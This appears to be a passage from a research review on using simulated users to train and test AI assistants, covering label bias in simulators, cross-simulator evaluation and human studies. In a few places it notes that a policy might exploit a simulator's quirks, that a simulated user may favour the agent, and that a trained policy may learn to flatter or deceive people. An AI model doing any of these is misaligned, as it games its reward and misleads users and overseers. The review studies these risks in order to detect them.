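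Models from the same family behaved most alike, so combining a self-played user with another model from the policy's family will probably add little variety. UserLM-8b's training data overlapped with the test conversations, which may have helped the second pair. Fifteen people checked that the method grouped similar behaviour together, but the researchers didn't train a policy with any of the mixtures. A policy might also learn to recognise each simulator and exploit it separately.

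### Starting from real conversations

A simulated conversation can begin with a real person's message, so the policy trains on opening requests as people word them, even if the rest of the conversation is simulated. This is easy to do once a developer has logs, and it works with a self-played user. In Suh and colleagues' automated tests, it did better than a fully simulated conversation, but their human study did not test it.

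Developers could also start the simulation after several real exchanges. The theorem on accumulated errors implies that simulating fewer turns allows less drift. In the earlier ten-turn example, taking the first five turns from a log would lower the bound from 5.5 to 1.5.

A policy that always starts in the middle of a conversation never practises opening one or recovering from its own early mistakes, which is also a disadvantage of training on logs. Varying the starting point would avoid the problem, but none of the experiments here compares different starting points.

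### When the policy changes but the logs don't

Unlike self-played users, learned simulators are trained on conversations between people and an older assistant, so some of what looks like the user's character may be a reaction to that assistant.

*Controllable User Simulation* (Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can keep a simulator's results from reflecting improvements in the assistant. Suppose a shop's assistant recommends one of two products. Customers buy the better one 80% of the time and the worse one 20%. The old assistant recommended each equally often, so half of the logged conversations ended in a purchase.

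A developer then labels every finished conversation "buys" or "doesn't buy" and trains a simulator to follow the label it gets. In new conversations, half of the simulated customers get each label, as in the logs. A new assistant that always recommends the better product would sell to 80% of real customers but still only 50% of simulated ones, because the label decides the outcome before the assistant recommends anything.

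Such a simulator would be useless for training. If every rollout of a task has the same label, they all end the same way, so GRPO can't reinforce a better recommendation.

The fault comes from the label, so it doesn't affect every learned simulator. A simulator that learned only to predict the customer's next message would learn that people usually buy the better product, and would report 80%. It can still go wrong when a policy leads it into conversations unlike any in the logs, as happened with the simulated customers of Taobao. Developers use labels to choose what kind of user appears, for instance to test an agent with frustrated customers. But if the old assistant's bad answers caused the frustration, a simulator given that label may keep simulating a frustrated customer however good the new answers are.

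Tennenholtz and colleagues propose three fixes:

- Use only traits that were fixed before the conversation began, such as low patience, and let frustration develop or fade in response to the agent.
- Have the simulator estimate the user's mood and intentions at every turn, from the conversation so far, before it writes the next message.
- Show the simulator the new agent's instructions, so that it can learn how users respond to different kinds of agent.

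They tested these fixes with shopping assistants that had different styles. People talked to all of the assistants, and the researchers trained simulators on conversations with nine of them and tested the simulators with four others. One of the four was extremely brief:

| Shopper | Words per message | Negative sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Real people | 11.7 | 11.9% |
| Simulator with labels from finished conversations | 25.4 | 26.8% |
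| The same, shown the agent's instructions | 13.2 | 16.4% |
| Simulator that estimates the user's state at each turn | 14.1 | 18.2% |
| The same, shown the agent's instructions | 11.8 | 12.2% |

Combining the last two fixes brought the simulated shoppers very close to real ones on these measures. The fixes helped less in general chat. Real users gradually refined their requests in 48.4% of conversations, but simulated users who estimated their state at each turn did so in only 30.2%. The fixes also give developers less control, since a developer who wants to test how an agent handles an angry customer can no longer guarantee that the simulated customer will get angry.

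The researchers studied these simulators for testing agents and didn't train a policy with them. Showing the simulator the agent's instructions would probably help less in training, because the policy's weights change at every update while its instructions stay the same. Estimating the user's state at each turn seems more suitable, because it requires no information about the policy.

A self-played user has not learned from these logs, but a developer can reintroduce the problem through the prompt. In one profile from *RealUserSim*, for example, the user asks for more examples when unsatisfied. That habit may reflect the assistant in the log as much as the person.

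### Testing with unfamiliar simulators

A rising reward is poor evidence that the policy has improved, whichever user the developer trains with. The easiest check is cross-simulator evaluation, which tests the policy with simulated users it didn't train with and can reveal that it has learned the habits of one simulator. This works best when the new users come from other model families and include some that learned from human data, since assistant models from different companies share many habits. The developer should also keep at least one simulator that plays no part in any training decision. If a simulator is used to choose the best saved version of the policy, that version may have won partly because of the simulator's quirks.

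When several simulators agree that a policy is good, they may all be making the same mistake. Zerhoudi measured this in *Wrong Together*, the study of six models described earlier, which used survey answers and not conversations. The models came from four families, and the study compared their answers to 60 questions with existing surveys. Each model's error has two parts:

error = part shared by all six models + part specific to this model

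Disagreement between the models reflects only the errors specific to each model. If all six overestimate support for a policy by 20 points, they agree perfectly even though they are all wrong. Shared error accounts for the 58% of error variance mentioned earlier, so agreement between the models was weak evidence that they were right.

Zerhoudi then used human answers from seven of the 12 countries to estimate the models' shared error on each question, and subtracted it from their estimates for the other five. The average error fell from 19.4 to 12.9 percentage points, but the disagreement between the models did not change. A developer who measured only disagreement would have missed both the original error and the improvement.

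Comparisons were more reliable than single estimates. About 65% of the shared error was the same in every country, so that part cancelled out in comparisons between countries. Disagreement was also better at flagging bad comparisons (AUC 0.87) than bad single estimates (0.71). By analogy, simulators may be better at ranking two policies than at predicting how well either will do. But an error cancels only if it affects both policies equally. If all the simulated users like long, tidy answers more than people do, they will all favour the policy that writes them.

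Disagreement between simulators can help developers decide which cases to check with people first, but checking only those cases to save money could still miss many errors. In a retrospective test, Zerhoudi set aside the fifth of comparisons with the most disagreement. This lowered the share that was wrong by more than 10 points from 63.7% to 54.8%, counting only comparisons where the data allowed a clear verdict.

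### Planting faults to test the checks

Developers also need to know whether their checks would detect a bad simulator. In the planted-fault tests described earlier, from *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (November 2026), Zhou and colleagues found that none of the four existing methods detected a simulated user that excused one agent's mistakes and gave it warmer feedback. This gap is serious for self-play, where the simulated user may favour replies in its own style.

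Their own method checks simulated users at three levels. The first checks whether simulated users rank agents in the same order as real users do. The second checks whether simulated users as a group behave like real ones, for example in how often they report errors or add requests. The third checks whether each simulated user has the same goal, requirements and manner as the person it represents. Together the three levels caught all ten faults, and only the ranking of agents caught the favouritism.

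The method is less reliable when only some of the users are faulty. Its group-level scores detected the problem perfectly when every simulated user approved broken work, but were no better than guessing when half or fewer did. The scores also failed to detect users who stopped too early, because the normal simulated users in this test talked for longer than real people, and cutting their conversations short made them look more realistic.

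Such scores are too imprecise to filter out unrealistic rollouts before training. With a threshold that let through 5% of the conversations with planted faults, the best individual-level score kept 68% of real conversations but discarded 90% of normal simulated ones, which a developer would want to keep.

Zhou and colleagues also compared six simulators using 351 real sessions in which people had built things such as web apps and games with an agent. Of the three levels, the simulator from *SimulatorArena* did best at ranking agents, and one based on detailed profiles of the real users did best at the other two. The method needs real sessions and many calls to judge models, but no new participants. It doesn't measure whether a policy trained with the simulator gets better at serving people.

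### Testing with people

Only a study with people can measure that directly, and it also covers risks that simulated tests miss, such as false beliefs that the policy and the simulated users share. The main obstacle is the number of conversations it needs. If a policy succeeds with 60% of people before training, a developer needs about 350 independent conversations with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 70% at the usual significance level. Detecting a rise to 65% takes nearly 1,500 with each version, a number that a simulator can produce in a few training steps.

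The design of a study with human participants matters as much as its size. Participants should also talk to the untrained policy, without knowing which version they are talking to. Without that comparison, as in Qian and colleagues' guessing games, nobody can tell how much of the success came from training. The human baseline for a simulator should come from people talking to the same agent as the simulator, since a better agent can otherwise be mistaken for an easier user. The participants should include the groups that simulated users represent worst, such as speakers of African American Vernacular English in Seshadri and colleagues' study.

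People can also be misled, so their ratings are not enough when the policy may have learned to flatter or deceive. A study of hotel bookings could check each booking against what the guest asked for, and contact the guest again after the stay. This costs more than collecting ratings alone and takes months, but it would reveal cases where a guest happily accepted a room that turned out to be noisy.
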